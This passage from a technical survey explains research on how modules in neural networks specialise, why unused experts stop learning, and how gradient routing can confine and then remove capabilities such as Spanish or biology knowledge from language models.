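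A pathway also learns faster when it serves more tasks. *The Neural Race Reduction* (Saxe, Sodhani and Lewallen, 2022) studies linear networks with gates that switch connections on or off for each example. The gates are fixed in advance, so the network learns its weights but not its routing. For starting weights that keep the patterns in the data separate, the paper derives exact equations for learning along every route through the network.

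The paper's main example has M kinds of input and M kinds of output, with a separate task for each pairing. The network can use one hidden pathway for all M² tasks, or a dedicated pathway for each. If P tasks pass through a hidden pathway, its middle layer learns at a rate proportional to P, and its first and last layers at a rate proportional to the square root of P. With M = 10, the middle layer of a fully shared pathway therefore learns 100 times as fast as that of a dedicated one when their weights are equal. If both kinds exist in one network, the shared pathway reduces the error first and leaves little error for the dedicated pathways to learn from.

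Sharing also allowed the network to perform tasks it had never trained on. In the simulations, shared pathways won reliably once training covered about 40 per cent of the pairings. Saxe and colleagues found a similar threshold on altered versions of the MNIST and CIFAR-10 image collections, with 10,000 and 1,600 tasks. The effect required small starting weights. With large ones, the network learned its training tasks just as well, but it kept different internal representations for different kinds of input and failed on new pairings.

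This race can work against a module reserved for one behaviour. In the Spanish example, B also learns from 1,000 English stories, so it may learn what the two languages have in common, such as plot structure, faster than A does, even if A had a head start on Spanish. A's advantage should be greatest for features specific to Spanish. Saxe and colleagues did not test such a case, and their equations describe which route learns fastest but do not cover whether an early lead survives.

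### Gates and weights that learn together

Saxe and colleagues supply the gates, but a network can also learn them. Sandbrink, Bauer and colleagues (2024), in *Flexible task abstractions emerge in linear networks with fast and bounded units*, train a network whose output is

$$y = \sum_p g_p W_p x$$

where each pathway has a weight matrix W_p and a single gate g_p, and gradient descent adjusts both. All pathways receive the input. The tasks come in long blocks, first one and then another, without any label or signal when the task changes. The researchers also make the gates learn faster than the weights and add penalties that discourage negative gates and push the gates towards a sum of one.

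With two tasks and two pathways, both weight matrices at first change to fit the current task, overwriting what they learned in the previous block. After several blocks, each matrix specialises in one task, and the network responds to a task switch mainly by changing its gates. In a control network without fast gates or penalties, the weights keep relearning each task.

Sandbrink and colleagues trace the specialisation to a feedback loop. Let G be the difference between the two gates and S the average difference in how well the two pathways match their own tasks. When the pathways are about equally specialised, the equations reduce to

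$$\tau_g\frac{dG}{dt} = S\,(\varepsilon_1-\varepsilon_2), \qquad \tau_w\frac{dS}{dt} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,G\,(\varepsilon_1-\varepsilon_2)$$

where ε₁ and ε₂ are the errors along the two tasks, and τ_g and τ_w are the times that gates and weights need to change. Better specialised weights make the gates separate faster, and separated gates direct more of the learning to the matching pathway.

A switch of task threatens this arrangement, because the gate for the old task is still open when the new task begins. For a network that is already fully specialised, Sandbrink and colleagues solve the equations exactly:

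$$S = \sqrt{1-\frac{\tau_g}{2\tau_w}\,(1-G^2)}$$

During the switch, G passes from 1 through 0 to −1, and S is lowest at the midpoint. If gates and weights change equally fast, S falls from 1 to 0.71 before it recovers. If the gates change ten times as fast as the weights, S falls only to 0.97, because the gates close a pathway before the new task can overwrite much of what the pathway holds.

Long blocks help the loop to start. When Sandbrink and colleagues varied block length but kept total training time constant, longer blocks gave more specialised weights. Each block only partly reverses the effect of the previous one, because the gates have changed in the meantime. Ordinary language model training shuffles its examples, so it mostly lacks long blocks. Seeding a module in a separate opening phase would supply one, but the unlabelled Spanish and English stories that follow would still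 be mixed.

A two-layer network without built-in gates also developed gate-like units when its second layer learned faster and had similar penalties. In another test, Sandbrink and colleagues attached their gated layer to a pretrained image network and alternated between two ways of labelling handwritten digits. After the first few switches, the gated network recovered its accuracy quickly, while a version without the constraints had to relearn each time.

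### How far the linear results reach

The exact results depend on strong simplifications. Shi and colleagues assume very wide layers, tiny steps, squared error and inputs whose components are uncorrelated. Like Saxe and colleagues, they also rely on starting weights that let each pattern be learned separately. In a language model, nonlinear layers mix the patterns, so progress on one can change the gradients for another.

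Some of the conclusions also hold without linearity. Concentration at greater depth and the lasting effect of an early block both appeared in ReLU and Tanh networks. *Make Haste Slowly* (2025) extends the equations for gated linear pathways to ReLU networks, which gives these experiments some theoretical support. But the networks were small and the tasks simple, and none of the experiments seeded a module with labelled examples and then tracked its share of unlabelled ones.

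The growth rule is also hard to apply to a real module by counting its layers. In many current language models, an expert or adapter multiplies the outputs of two matrices and passes the result through a third. For small inputs it therefore behaves roughly like a product of three weights, for which the rule predicts a growing lead. The usual starting weights, Adam and large steps each weaken that prediction, while an ordinary penalty on squared weights strengthens it, and depth alone does not determine which effect is larger.

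## Why do unused modules stop learning, and can they recover?

When two pathways process every input, the weaker one usually keeps learning a little, but when a router selects only one module, the other learns nothing. Researchers encountered this problem in competitive learning, a method for sorting inputs into groups without labels, long before language models had experts.

### A unit that never wins

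In competitive learning, we can picture each unit's weights as a position among the inputs. When an input arrives, the closest unit wins and moves a fixed fraction of the way towards it, while the others stay where they are. Rumelhart and Zipser (1986), in *Competitive Learning*, found that the units tend to settle near the centres of groups in the data, provided the groups are distinct.

Suppose the inputs alternate between 1 and 3, unit A starts at 4, and unit B starts at 9. The unit closer to each input wins and moves halfway to it. The first input, 1, is 3 away from A and 8 away from B, so A moves to 2.5. After a few more inputs, A swings between about 1.67 and 2.33 and is never more than about 1.33 from the next input. B is always at least 6 away, so it never wins or moves. It becomes a dead unit only because of where it started. If it had started at 4.2, it would have won the sixth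 input and every 3 after it.

Rumelhart and Zipser encountered this problem when they trained units on pictures of letters. Many points of the picture grid were never active, so a unit with most of its weight on those points might never win. They also describe how, around 1960, Frank Rosenblatt's first rule for dividing patterns into two sets strengthened whichever set already had the majority, until one set contained every pattern. He solved this by shrinking all the weights by a fixed fraction before each increase, which made an equal division stable. Forgetting has a similar effect in Kiselev's model.

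### Letting losers learn a little

Rumelhart and Zipser tried two remedies. In "leaky learning", losing units also move towards each input, but at a tenth of the winner's rate. In the example, B would move 5 per cent of the way towards each input and first win on the 24th. The other remedy gives each unit a threshold that rises when it wins and falls when it loses, so an idle unit becomes steadily more sensitive. The two remedies worked about equally well in their experiments.

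The drawback of leaky learning is that the losing units never stop moving. After B takes the 3s, A still moves slightly towards every 3, so it ends up swinging between about 1.10 and 1.19 instead of settling at 1. In *Adding a Conscience to Competitive Learning* (1988), DeSieno objected that leaky learning pulls all the units towards the average input.

### DeSieno's conscience

DeSieno left losing units where they were and changed the competition instead. After each input, the algorithm finds the nearest unit, updates a running estimate pᵢ of how often each of the N units is nearest, and computes a bias bᵢ:

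$$p_i \leftarrow p_i + B\,(y_i - p_i), \qquad b_i = C\left(\frac{1}{N} - p_i\right)$$

Here yᵢ is 1 for the nearest unit and 0 for the others, B is a small constant that sets how quickly the estimate changes, and C sets the strength of the bias. The unit with the smallest value of

$$\lVert w_i - x\rVert^2 - b_i$$

then moves towards the input, where wᵢ is the unit's position and x is the input. A frequent winner has a negative bias, which makes it seem further away than it is. Since pᵢ counts only wins without the bias, an idle unit keeps its advantage until it can win unaided.

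The method can rescue more distant units when the constant C is larger. In the example, the squared distances to an input of 3 are about 1.8 for A and 36 for B. With two units, the biases can differ by at most C, so B stays dead unless C is above 34. DeSieno used a C of 10, but for inputs between 0 and 1, which give much smaller squared distances.

The simulations used 15 units, all starting at 0.5. Each input was the product of two random numbers between 0 and 1, so small values were the most common. With a learning rate of 0.03, ordinary competitive learning had not distributed the units properly after 32,000 inputs. With the conscience, the units won about equally often after 3,200. With learning rates of 0.10 and 0.01, several units in the ordinary version had not won any inputs by the end of the run.

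DeSieno then removed all inputs between 0.2 and 0.4. In the ordinary version, only one unit crossed the gap, and it won every input below 0.2. If the remaining inputs kept their relative frequencies, that unit handled about 69 per cent of them while the other 14 units shared the rest. With the conscience, the units spread over both sides of the gap.

The bias rule that now balances experts in language models works much the same way. Brains may do something similar. Tal, Peled and Siegelmann simulated a patch of cortex in which a delayed self-inhibiting circuit restrained overly successful regions and solved the dead-unit problem (*Biologically inspired load balancing mechanism in neocortical competitive learning*, 2014).

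### How a trained gate suppresses an expert

An expert outside the top k gets no gradient from the prediction error, but it can still be selected again. Its score depends partly on the token's internal representation, which changes as earlier layers learn. The scores of the selected experts may also fall.

A gate that blends all its experts with softmax weights never cuts one off completely. Even so, Xu and colleagues show that an expert with a very small weight can take a long time to recover. Suppose there are two experts, and let x now stand for the suppressed expert's routing weight. Let Δ be its advantage, meaning the rate at which the loss would fall if the layer shifted weight to it from its rival. The gradient raises the suppressed expert's score at the rate x(1 − x)Δ and lowers the rival's at the same rate. Softmax then multiplies the change in the score difference by another x(1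 − x), so

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = 2x^2(1-x)^2\Delta$$

At x = 0.001, the expert's weight grows about 60,000 times more slowly than at x = 0.5, even with the same advantage. The expert itself also learns slowly, because its routing weight scales its gradient. A suppressed expert is therefore unlikely to develop the advantage it needs to recover.

For any number of experts, Xu and colleagues derive

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = x(1-x)^2\,\Gamma, \qquad \Gamma = \Lambda + x\Big(1+\sum_k w_k^2\Big)\Delta, \qquad \Lambda = \sum_k w_k^2\,(m_k - \bar m)$$

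The sums run over all experts except the suppressed one. Each wₖ is expert k's share of their combined weight, mₖ is the rate at which the loss would rise if the layer used more of expert k, and m̄ is the average of mₖ weighted by wₖ. The advantage Δ is now m̄ minus the suppressed expert's m.

The term Λ measures whether the other experts with the most weight are also the most harmful. If they are, their scores fall quickly, and the suppressed expert gains weight even when it is no better than average. For example, if two other experts have shares of 0.8 and 0.2, with m equal to 0.1 and −0.1 respectively, Λ is 0.019. At x = 0.001, an advantage of 0.1 would add only 0.00017 to this. If the leading expert were the helpful one instead, Λ would be −0.019, and the suppressed expert would keep losing weight unless its advantage were above about 11.

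### How long recovery takes

If Γ stays constant, the suppressed weight at first grows exponentially, and the recovery time depends on the logarithm of 1/x. If Γ shrinks in proportion to x, the time depends on 1/x itself. The integrals that Xu and colleagues derive give the following times to reach a weight of one half, with Γ equal to 1 in one case and to x in the other:

| Starting weight | Time if Γ = 1 | Time if Γ = x |
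|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.1 | 13 |
| 0.01 | 5.6 | 108 |
| 0.001 | 7.9 | 1,013 |
| 0.0001 | 10.2 | 10,017 |

One unit of time is the number of updates whose learning rates add up to 1. With a learning rate of 0.01 for the scores, an expert at 0.001 would need about 800 updates in the faster case and about 100,000 in the slower one.

With two experts, Λ is zero, so recovery under a constant advantage is always slow. With more experts, recovery is fast only if Λ stays positive, which requires the leading experts to remain the wrong ones, but training tends to move weight away from them. Xu and colleagues built artificial gradients for both cases, and the simulated recovery times matched the formulas to within one part in a million. This confirms the mathematics but does not show which case is typical of real networks.

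Recovery time also depends on the optimiser. For two experts with an advantage of 1, plain gradient descent on the scores takes about 506 units of time to raise a weight from 0.001 to one half. A rule with only one factor of x(1 − x) takes 6.9, and gradient descent directly on the probabilities takes 1.0. Adam equalises step sizes, so it might take closer to 6.9. But a real gate uses the same parameters for other inputs, whose gradients also affect the step sizes.

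### Is the concentration permanent?

Two models seem to conflict on whether a neglected expert can be permanently excluded. In the model that Xu and colleagues analyse, all experts learn towards one shared target, and every expert keeps some weight in the long run. In Kiselev's model, a lopsided state sustains itself indefinitely once reinforcement is strong enough.

The difference is easiest to see with the experts first held fixed. Xu and colleagues consider three experts whose outputs are the points (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), with a target of (0.35, −0.20). The layer can only produce weighted averages of these points. The closest average to the target is (0.35, 0), which uses 65 per cent of the first expert, 35 per cent of the second and none of the third. The error never falls below 0.2, so the router keeps lowering the third expert's weight. The weights started equal, and by time 2,000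 the third expert's weight had fallen to 0.0016.

If the experts learn too, the first two can move towards the target, and the error shrinks at least as fast as e^(−ηt/n), where n is the number of experts and η is the experts' learning rate relative to the router's. The scores change at a rate proportional to the error, so their total movement is finite and they settle at finite values. Softmax therefore gives every expert a positive weight.

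A positive weight may still be tiny. Suppose two experts start with equal weights, an initial error of 1 and an initial output matrix of norm 1. With η = 1, the theorem guarantees only that each expert's weight stays above about six in a million. With η = 0.1, the bound is about 10⁻⁵². These are worst-case bounds, and the actual weights may be much higher. But when experts learn slowly, the router behaves for a long time almost as it would if they were fixed, and its weights may become highly concentrated before the error disappears.

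The theorem does not guarantee recovery either. When the error reaches zero, the scores stop changing, so a suppressed expert's weight stays where it is. The concentration is temporary only in that this weight does not keep shrinking towards zero. Adding weight decay might slowly move the scores back together, though it could also bring back some of the error.

Kiselev's rule gives the same reward for every selection, so the reward can balance forgetting indefinitely. The two results are compatible, but they differ in whether the push towards the leading expert stops once the error is gone.

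Language models fit neither description exactly. Their error never reaches zero, because no model can predict text perfectly. But once a model predicts as well as it can, the updates from different tokens can cancel out, which would end the push on average. The push is more likely to last if the experts are frozen or too small to learn what they receive. The proof also doesn't cover hard selection, because it assumes that every expert always contributes to the output.

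### Reviving suppressed experts in a Transformer

Xu and colleagues also suppressed experts in a trained language model and measured how many recovered. The model had six layers with eight experts each, two selected per token. They trained it to predict news articles sorted into topics, using AdamW without load balancing or random noise in the router. After 29,950 training steps, they chose one expert in each of the four middle layers and held its routing probability down for 1,024 steps.

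One experiment released a suppressed expert and continued training for another 1,024 steps. An expert counted as recovered if its average probability was at least 5 per cent at two evaluations in a row, 64 steps apart. Over eight runs and four layers, 24 of 32 experts recovered. When each expert could accept only a limited number of tokens, 29 of 32 recovered. None recovered while the suppression continued. A neglected expert can therefore recover without load balancing, at least if it was well trained beforehand.

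A second experiment tested what brings the suppressed expert back. The researchers set its average probability to 0.5, 1, 2 or 4 per cent, then trained two copies of the model on the same batches for 1,024 steps. One copy trained normally. In the other, the researchers changed the router gradients for articles on the topic where the suppressed expert had been strongest. They replaced the gradients of this expert and a leading rival with the average of the two, so that these articles could no longer directly favour one over the other.

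The table shows the results of 16 paired runs without a limit on tokens per expert. The second column gives the required change in log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p) for a probability p:

| Starting probability | Log-odds change needed to reach 5% | Recovered, normal training | Recovered, averaged gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 2.35 | 10.9% | 6.3% |
| 1% | 1.65 | 23.4% | 17.2% |
| 2% | 0.95 | 57.8% | 39.1% |
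| 4% | 0.23 | 85.9% | 81.3% |

The average recovery time rose from 796 steps to 841, a difference of 44 (95 per cent confidence interval 31 to 58), with runs that had not recovered counted as 1,024 steps. In eight paired runs with a limit on tokens per expert, it rose from 811 to 870, a difference of 59 (interval 40 to 81). On individual tokens from the selected topic where the expert started below 5 per cent, averaging the gradients reduced the gain in log-odds by 0.19 without the limit and 0.23 with it.

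So an expert recovers partly through the inputs it used to handle best, though many experts recovered even without this direct signal. The researchers did not test an equally large change to the gradients in another direction, so it is unclear how much of the delay comes from this particular contrast. They also chose average recovery time as a measure only after seeing the recovery curves.

Starting probability had a much larger effect than the intervention. Only about one in nine experts that started at 0.5 per cent recovered within 1,024 steps, though that is a short time compared with the earlier training. The experiment did not test whether recovery time grows with the logarithm of 1/x or with 1/x. It also did not include experts that had never learned anything, which would contribute less when the router selected them again.

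### What revival means for a seeded module

Capture is more stable when the other module can't learn the behaviour. In the Spanish example, if the gate never sends B a Spanish story, B can't learn Spanish from those stories and so can't compete with A. Even if B is active and handles all the English, A is protected in the same way as long as B's weight on Spanish is tiny. B is more likely to compete with A if it already knows some Spanish, because Spanish stories can then help it recover, as the articles on the selected topic did.

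Rules that revive dead units weaken this protection. Zhang (2026), in *E = T·H/(O+B)*, reports that the number of experts receiving less than 1 per cent of total use fell from 12 of 16 to 4 during one run with a load-balancing loss, although the counts of dead and active experts in the same table don't add up. The revived experts' inputs must come from other modules, and a rule based only on total use may take them from a seeded module.

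How much A can lose depends on how common the behaviour is. The Neural Network Toolbox manual page *Bias Learning Rule (learncon)*, which describes a conscience-like method, notes that a region with more inputs attracts more units, which divide it into smaller parts. Suppose a behaviour makes up a fraction s of all inputs, each input goes to one of N modules, and the rule enforces exactly equal use. A can then process at most a fraction 1/(sN) of the behaviour's inputs.

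With equal numbers of Spanish and English stories, this limit is 100 per cent for two modules and 50 per cent for four. With 64 modules and a behaviour that makes up a tenth of the inputs, it is 16 per cent, which is too low for capture whatever the size of the seed.

But equal use is only one possible target. With four modules, a developer who knew that half the stories were Spanish could set A's target at one half and each of the others' at one sixth. The rule would still revive an idle module but would no longer force Spanish stories out of A.

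## Does a seeded module take in unlabelled instances?

Unlike a trained gate, gradient routing lets a module learn from unlabelled examples, but it doesn't determine which parameters will learn from them. Cloud and colleagues, who introduced the method in 2024, reported that a module seeded with some examples of a behaviour also took in much of what the network learned from similar unlabelled ones, an effect they called absorption. Two later groups looked for absorption in other networks and measured what remained after they removed the module.

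### The first experiments

Cloud and colleagues used the original procedure, called expand, route, ablate, when training a language model with 28 million parameters on 400,000 simple children's stories. They wanted to remove what the model learned from stories that mention trees, forests or woodlands, which made up a fifth of the data. They first added 64 neurons to each of five layers. During training, words typical of tree stories updated the new neurons normally, while masks weakened or reversed their effect on the original neurons in those layers. They then deleted the new neurons and briefly retrained the model on 64 other stories to repair incidental damage.

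The mask depended on how much more common a word was in tree stories than elsewhere. For "tree", the mask multiplied the original neurons' gradients by −0.75, so each labelled occurrence pushed these neurons to predict the word less well. For "bird", which was about four times as common in tree stories as elsewhere, the multiplier works out at roughly 0.3, and for "water" it was close to 1.

The researchers imitated incomplete labelling by labelling only some of the tree stories and treating the rest as ordinary text. Whenever labels were missing, their method raised the loss on tree stories more than data filtering did, even after they retrained the models on 64 tree stories. They also trained a control model with the same extra neurons but no masks, then deleted those neurons and retrained it in the same way. The deletion had almost no effect, so the method's effect depended on the routing.

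Cloud and colleagues also tried an older design called DEMix, which has one expert per layer for labelled tree stories and another for everything else, including unlabelled tree stories. Unless every tree story had a label, switching to the second expert lowered the loss on tree stories. The first expert never processed an unlabelled story, so it could not learn from any. They therefore propose that absorption requires the module to take part in predicting unlabelled examples, because the features it built from labelled ones then reduce the error and leave the other parameters less to learn.

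In a larger test, on a model with 0.7 billion parameters, the researchers labelled only 20 words and word fragments, such as "virus", "DNA" and "vaccine", and routed them to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers. Deleting those neurons raised the loss by 1.69 nats on biology text and by 1.94 on ordinary web text. After some retraining on web text and then on two biology passages, the loss on biology was still 0.18 above its original value, compared with 0.03 for web text. Leaving the 20 labelled words out of the calculation only reduced the biology figure to 0.17, so the effect extended well beyond those words.

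The comparison somewhat favours the method, because training for 32 steps on varied web text can repair more than training for 20 steps on the same two passages. In a later check with the ordinary training mixture, the loss on biology stayed about 0.1 nats above its starting value, while the loss on web text almost recovered.

Another experiment routed the single word "California" to one dimension of a model's internal representation. The words whose output weights then pointed most strongly along that dimension included "Oregon", "Colorado" and "Texas". This is weaker evidence of absorption, because related words tend to have similar output weights in any language model.

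The same paper combined a label rule with a trained gate. A small agent learned to walk to two kinds of square on a five-by-five grid, with one expert intended for each kind. Labelled episodes updated only the matching expert and trained the gate to select it, while unlabelled episodes updated everything. When each square had a 5 per cent chance of carrying a label, forcing the gate towards one expert steered the agent about as well as the comparison methods did with six times as many labels. The experts had therefore kept their separate roles even though the large majority of episodes were unlabelled.

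General performance suffered in the story experiment, and it got worse as the researchers routed more data. After ablation, the model wrote partly garbled stories even on unrelated subjects. When Shilov and colleagues later ran this form of gradient routing on Wikipedia, the finished model was only about as good as a filtered model 20 per cent of the way through its training.

### A stricter mask

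Shilov and colleagues changed where the mask acts. The 2024 version blocks gradients at neuron outputs, which also stops them from reaching earlier layers and disturbs learning there. The newer version computes every gradient normally, then zeroes the unwanted ones just before the update. It also covers all layers, whereas the 2024 version let some parameters outside the module learn from labelled examples.

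The reserved module consists of 64 neurons and one attention head in every layer. Attention heads carry information from one position in the text to another. When the aim is to remove Spanish, labelled Spanish text updates only this module, unlabelled text can update the whole model, and the model runs on labelled English text with the module off.

The one exception in the bilingual experiment was the table of numbers that represents each token. The researchers trained it on all the data because Spanish has many tokens that English lacks, and they kept it when they removed the module.

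### Leakage in a bilingual model

The experiment was a large version of the Spanish example. Shilov and colleagues had a language model translate a collection of English children's stories into Spanish, then trained a 64-million-parameter model on one pass through the combined 1.2 billion tokens. They left most of the English unlabelled and varied the fraction of the Spanish that was unlabelled. After training, they removed the module and measured the loss on Spanish.

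A network trained on filtered data soon became good at Spanish as the unlabelled fraction grew. The seeded network without its module improved much more slowly. With 1 per cent of the Spanish unlabelled, it predicted Spanish almost as badly as a network that had never seen any. Its English was slightly worse than the filtered network's, and roughly matched the level the filtered network had reached after 80 per cent of its training.

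To put a number on what the rest of the network had learned, the researchers trained ordinary networks on all the English plus increasing amounts of Spanish. This gave a curve from which they could read off how much Spanish an ordinary network needs to reach a given loss. They then defined

$$\text{leakage} = \frac{\text{Spanish tokens an ordinary network needs to reach the same loss}}{\text{unlabelled Spanish tokens in the seeded run}}$$

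With a fifth of the Spanish unlabelled, the seeded network processed 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens. With its module removed, it was as good at Spanish as an ordinary network trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens. Leakage, the ratio of the second count to the first, was 0.0067. Under data filtering, leakage is always 1, because the whole network learns from every unlabelled token in the usual way.

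In the 64-million-parameter model, leakage stayed between 0.005 and 0.02 for unlabelled fractions of up to 40 per cent. Leakage fell steadily as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters. A larger module did not cause this, because the module kept the same number of neurons per layer and its share of each layer fell from 1/8 to 1/32. The larger models also trained on more data, including more labelled Spanish, so model size may not explain the whole trend.

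These leakage figures may be too low for two reasons. Shilov and colleagues recalibrated the output probabilities for their main comparison of losses but not for leakage, so the loss may understate how much Spanish the network has learned. A network that is slightly worse at language in general will also tend to predict Spanish worse, which makes leakage look lower.

Low leakage also does not show how much the module learned from the unlabelled stories. In the runs with these figures, at least 60 per cent of the Spanish was labelled, compared with 20 per cent in the running example. The module may have learned so much from the labelled stories that little error remained to be corrected by training on the unlabelled ones. The rest of the network would then fail to learn Spanish, as absorption predicts, but the module would also have learned little from the unlabelled stories. Either outcome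 is useful to someone who wants to delete Spanish, but only learning from unlabelled stories would show that the module keeps collecting the behaviour.

### Biology in Wikipedia

The researchers created the labelling errors in the bilingual experiment themselves, but their second experiment relied on errors that occur naturally. They trained a model with 254 million parameters on 3.7 billion tokens of English Wikipedia and used Wikipedia's topic classifier to identify biology articles, which made up 3.7 per cent of the text. Articles on medicine or chemistry often contain some biology, but they were not labelled as biology.

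For comparison, a weak filter removed only the biology articles. A strict filter also removed medicine, chemistry, and earth and environment. Shilov and colleagues converted each loss into a compute penalty, which is how much less computation an ordinary network would need to do equally well:

| Test text | Weak filter | Strict filter | Seeded module removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 95% | 96% | 99% |
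| Related subjects | 7% | 67% | 38% |
| General subjects | −10% | −15% | 5% |

The negative numbers mean that the filtered networks did better than the ordinary one, because they used the freed computation on other articles. The seeded network was trained on all the articles on medicine and chemistry, but without its module it did worse on biology than a network trained without those articles. This would be expected if the module had absorbed the incidental biology in them. Repeating the experiment with military topics instead of biology gave similar results.

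However, the network was already poor at biology before the module was removed. With the module on, the compute penalty for biology was 85 per cent, so the whole network had learned only as much biology as an ordinary one would with 15 per cent of the computation. Much of the biology missing after ablation was therefore never learned, probably because a small module had to learn from the labelled articles on its own.

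A variant with 256 reserved neurons per layer and looser masks gives better evidence that the module held the ability. Its biology penalty was 30 per cent with the module on and 88 per cent with it off. The looser masks let biology articles update some shared parameters, so this version removed slightly less biology than the filters did.

The researchers also retrained the networks on a mixture of biology and other text to see how quickly the knowledge returned. The seeded network and the strictly filtered one each needed 350 steps to match an ordinary network, and the weakly filtered one needed 325. A network that had learned biology and then undergone standard unlearning needed only 50, so most of the biology knowledge was absent from the seeded network rather than hidden in it. In another comparison, with the networks matched on general knowledge, the seeded network at first recovered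 faster than the weakly filtered one, so the ablation had probably made some of its remaining biology knowledge temporarily unusable.

### Several modules in one network

A developer might want to remove virology for most users but keep it for vetted researchers, and do the same with other subjects. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, designed a network for this purpose. Every layer has a large core block of neurons and several small modules, one per subject, whose outputs add up:

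$$h_{\text{out}} = E_{\text{core}}(h_{\text{in}}) + \sum_i m_i\,E_i(h_{\text{in}})$$

The switch mᵢ is 1 if module i is on and 0 if it is off. Labels set the switches during training and the developer sets them afterwards, so there is no trained gate.

Text labelled as virology runs through the core and the virology module. The module always learns from it, but the core learns from it only with some probability, which the paper calls the auxiliary spread. General text always updates the core. With a second probability, one randomly chosen module is also switched on and learns from the general text, so that the core learns to work both with and without modules.

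The auxiliary spread controls a trade-off. Roland and colleagues varied it from 0 to 1 in a model with 26 million parameters trained on children's stories sorted by topic. They measured ability as a compute ratio, the fraction of an ordinary network's training after which it reached the same loss:

| Auxiliary spread | General stories | Topic, module on | Topic, module off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.69 |
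| 1 | 0.97 | 1.04 | 0.89 |

Letting the core learn from the labelled topics improved everything the developer wanted to keep, but the network retained more of each topic after ablation. With a spread of 0.3, the module-off ratio was 0.77, close to the 0.78 of networks trained on filtered data. Zero is not a realistic target for this ratio, because knowledge of general English helps with any topic.

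The largest experiments covered virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. The text on these four subjects was together 1 per cent as long as the general text. The researchers trained networks of seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, and gave the larger ones more text. At every size, the modular network with only virology switched on performed much like a filtered network, trained only on general text and virology. As the models grew, both kinds of network became weaker in the other three subjects relative to an ordinary network, possibly because larger models gain more from subject-specific text and less from general language patterns.

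Roland and colleagues did only one run at each of the two largest sizes. At 5 billion parameters, the network did unexpectedly well on virology, which they attribute to a change in how they combined gradients from different batches, after which they should have sampled virology text less often. More importantly for absorption, every example in these scaling runs had a correct label, so the runs show that labelled learning can stay in its module at 5 billion parameters but not what would happen to unlabelled text at that size.

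### Half the labels missing

To test unlabelled text, Roland and colleagues removed the labels from half of the training data for a network with 400 million parameters. When a batch had no label, the core and all four modules were on and learned from it. They compared this with two alternatives that used the same labels. One was data filtering, which treated unlabelled text as general. The other trained a core on the general and unlabelled text, then froze it and trained a separate adapter for each subject.

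With all modules or adapters off, the average results over three runs were:

| Method | Remaining ability in the four subjects | General ability |
|---|---|---|
| Modules trained with gradient routing | 0.60 | 0.96 |
| Data filtering | 0.85 | 0.99 |
| Separate adapters | 0.85 | 0.99 |

The adapters did no better than filtering because the core had already learned from the unlabelled virology before the virology adapter existed. The modules, which were present throughout, had an advantage of 0.25, many times the reported uncertainty of about 0.01. Roland and colleagues attribute this advantage to absorption, but add that nobody has yet investigated that explanation directly.

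The result comes from one model size and one unlabelled fraction. To get good performance, the researchers also had to reduce each module from about 10 per cent of the size of an ordinary network's block to 1.25 per cent, and the core to 95 per cent. The steady fall in leakage up to 64 million parameters and the fully labelled runs up to 5 billion make it plausible that larger models would behave similarly, but neither tests this. Anthropic, where two of the researchers work, notes that the method is untested at the scale of its leading models and that the evaluations measure next-token prediction instead of performance on real tasks.

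### Practice without the module

Both newer methods also train the network to work without its module. Shilov and colleagues switch the module off for text confidently labelled as general, and Roland and colleagues usually do the same. This makes the ablation test fairer, because a high loss after the module is removed is less likely to come from general damage. But it may also cause part of the separation that both groups attribute to masked gradients and absorption.

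In the running example, suppose A is off for labelled English stories and on for all Spanish ones. B then learns to predict English by itself but never has to predict Spanish without A, so some of what B learns about Spanish may come to depend on signals from A. Switching A off would make this knowledge unusable even though B still stores it, and A would seem to have learned more about Spanish than it had. Slow relearning, as in the Wikipedia experiment, is evidence against a large effect of this kind.

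The sweep over auxiliary spread indicates roughly how much the switching could contribute. At a spread of 1, labelled examples always updated the core as well as the module, so the masks no longer protected the core. Removing the module still reduced the remaining ability from 1 to 0.89, about half as large a drop as filtering produced, which was from 1 to 0.78. The labels therefore moved some of the learning just by controlling when each module was on. Lowering the spread to 0 reduced the remaining ability to 0.69, so blocking the updates also had a substantial effect, though some of this decrease came from the general loss of ability at that setting.

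A second sweep varied how often a random module was on for general text. When one was always on, the core was never trained alone. Remaining ability in the removed topics was still low, at 0.71, but general ability without any modules also fell to 0.79, so the low figure partly reflects damage to the whole network. Both sweeps used fully labelled data, so they do not show how switching affects unlabelled examples.

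In their Wikipedia experiments, Shilov and colleagues also tested versions of their method that let biology articles update more of the parameters outside the module. These versions separated biology from other knowledge less well than the full method or either filter did. This again suggests that the gradient masks matter, although the versions also differ in which parameters count as reserved, as well as in which gradients pass.

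In the 2024 experiments, the extra neurons stayed on throughout training, so the advantage over filtering cannot have come from training without them. In the tree-story experiment, however, the negative multiplier meant that training on labelled words worsened the original neurons' predictions, which could have cancelled some of what those neurons learned from unlabelled tree stories.

Cloud and colleagues checked whether suppression explained the result by comparing their ablated model with one that had never seen a tree story. Suppression should have given the routed words an unusually high loss, but their loss was lower than in the comparison model, while the loss on other words in tree stories was higher. The virology experiment avoids this complication almost entirely because its multiplier was practically zero, but it had no matching run without routing.

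The most direct control would repeat the half-labelled test with the same switching but no blocked gradients. Another would compare a module trained only on the labelled examples with one that also received the unlabelled examples, to measure what the module took in from them. The reported controls include neither comparison, and mainly show that the rest of the network learned less than it would have under filtering. In the bilingual model, Spanish text did produce larger gradients in the module, but that model was trained with all the Spanish labelled.

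In all three studies, labelled examples also kept arriving throughout training, so none of them tested whether the module would keep its lead on unlabelled data alone. Where the researchers withheld labels, they did so without regard to content, so the labelled examples covered the same kinds of text as the unlabelled ones. Ward and colleagues contrast this random label noise with monitors that have systematic blind spots, where the module would have to take in kinds of behaviour that were never labelled.

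## Does it take in instances that the labels systematically miss?

Suppose 5 per cent of the Spanish stories are detective stories. If the 200 labels are assigned at random, about ten go to detective stories, so module A gets some practice on every kind of story it will later process. If the labels come from a detector that recognises only fairy tales, A gets no practice on detective stories, and labelling more fairy tales doesn't help. A can then take in the detective stories only if what it learned from fairy tales also works for them.

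In Cloud and colleagues' biology experiment, removing the module also made the model worse at words beyond the 20 labelled ones, which is an early hint that a module can take in instances the labels systematically miss. The training text in that experiment was fixed, though, and a systematic gap in the labels is more dangerous in reinforcement learning, where the model produces its own training data.

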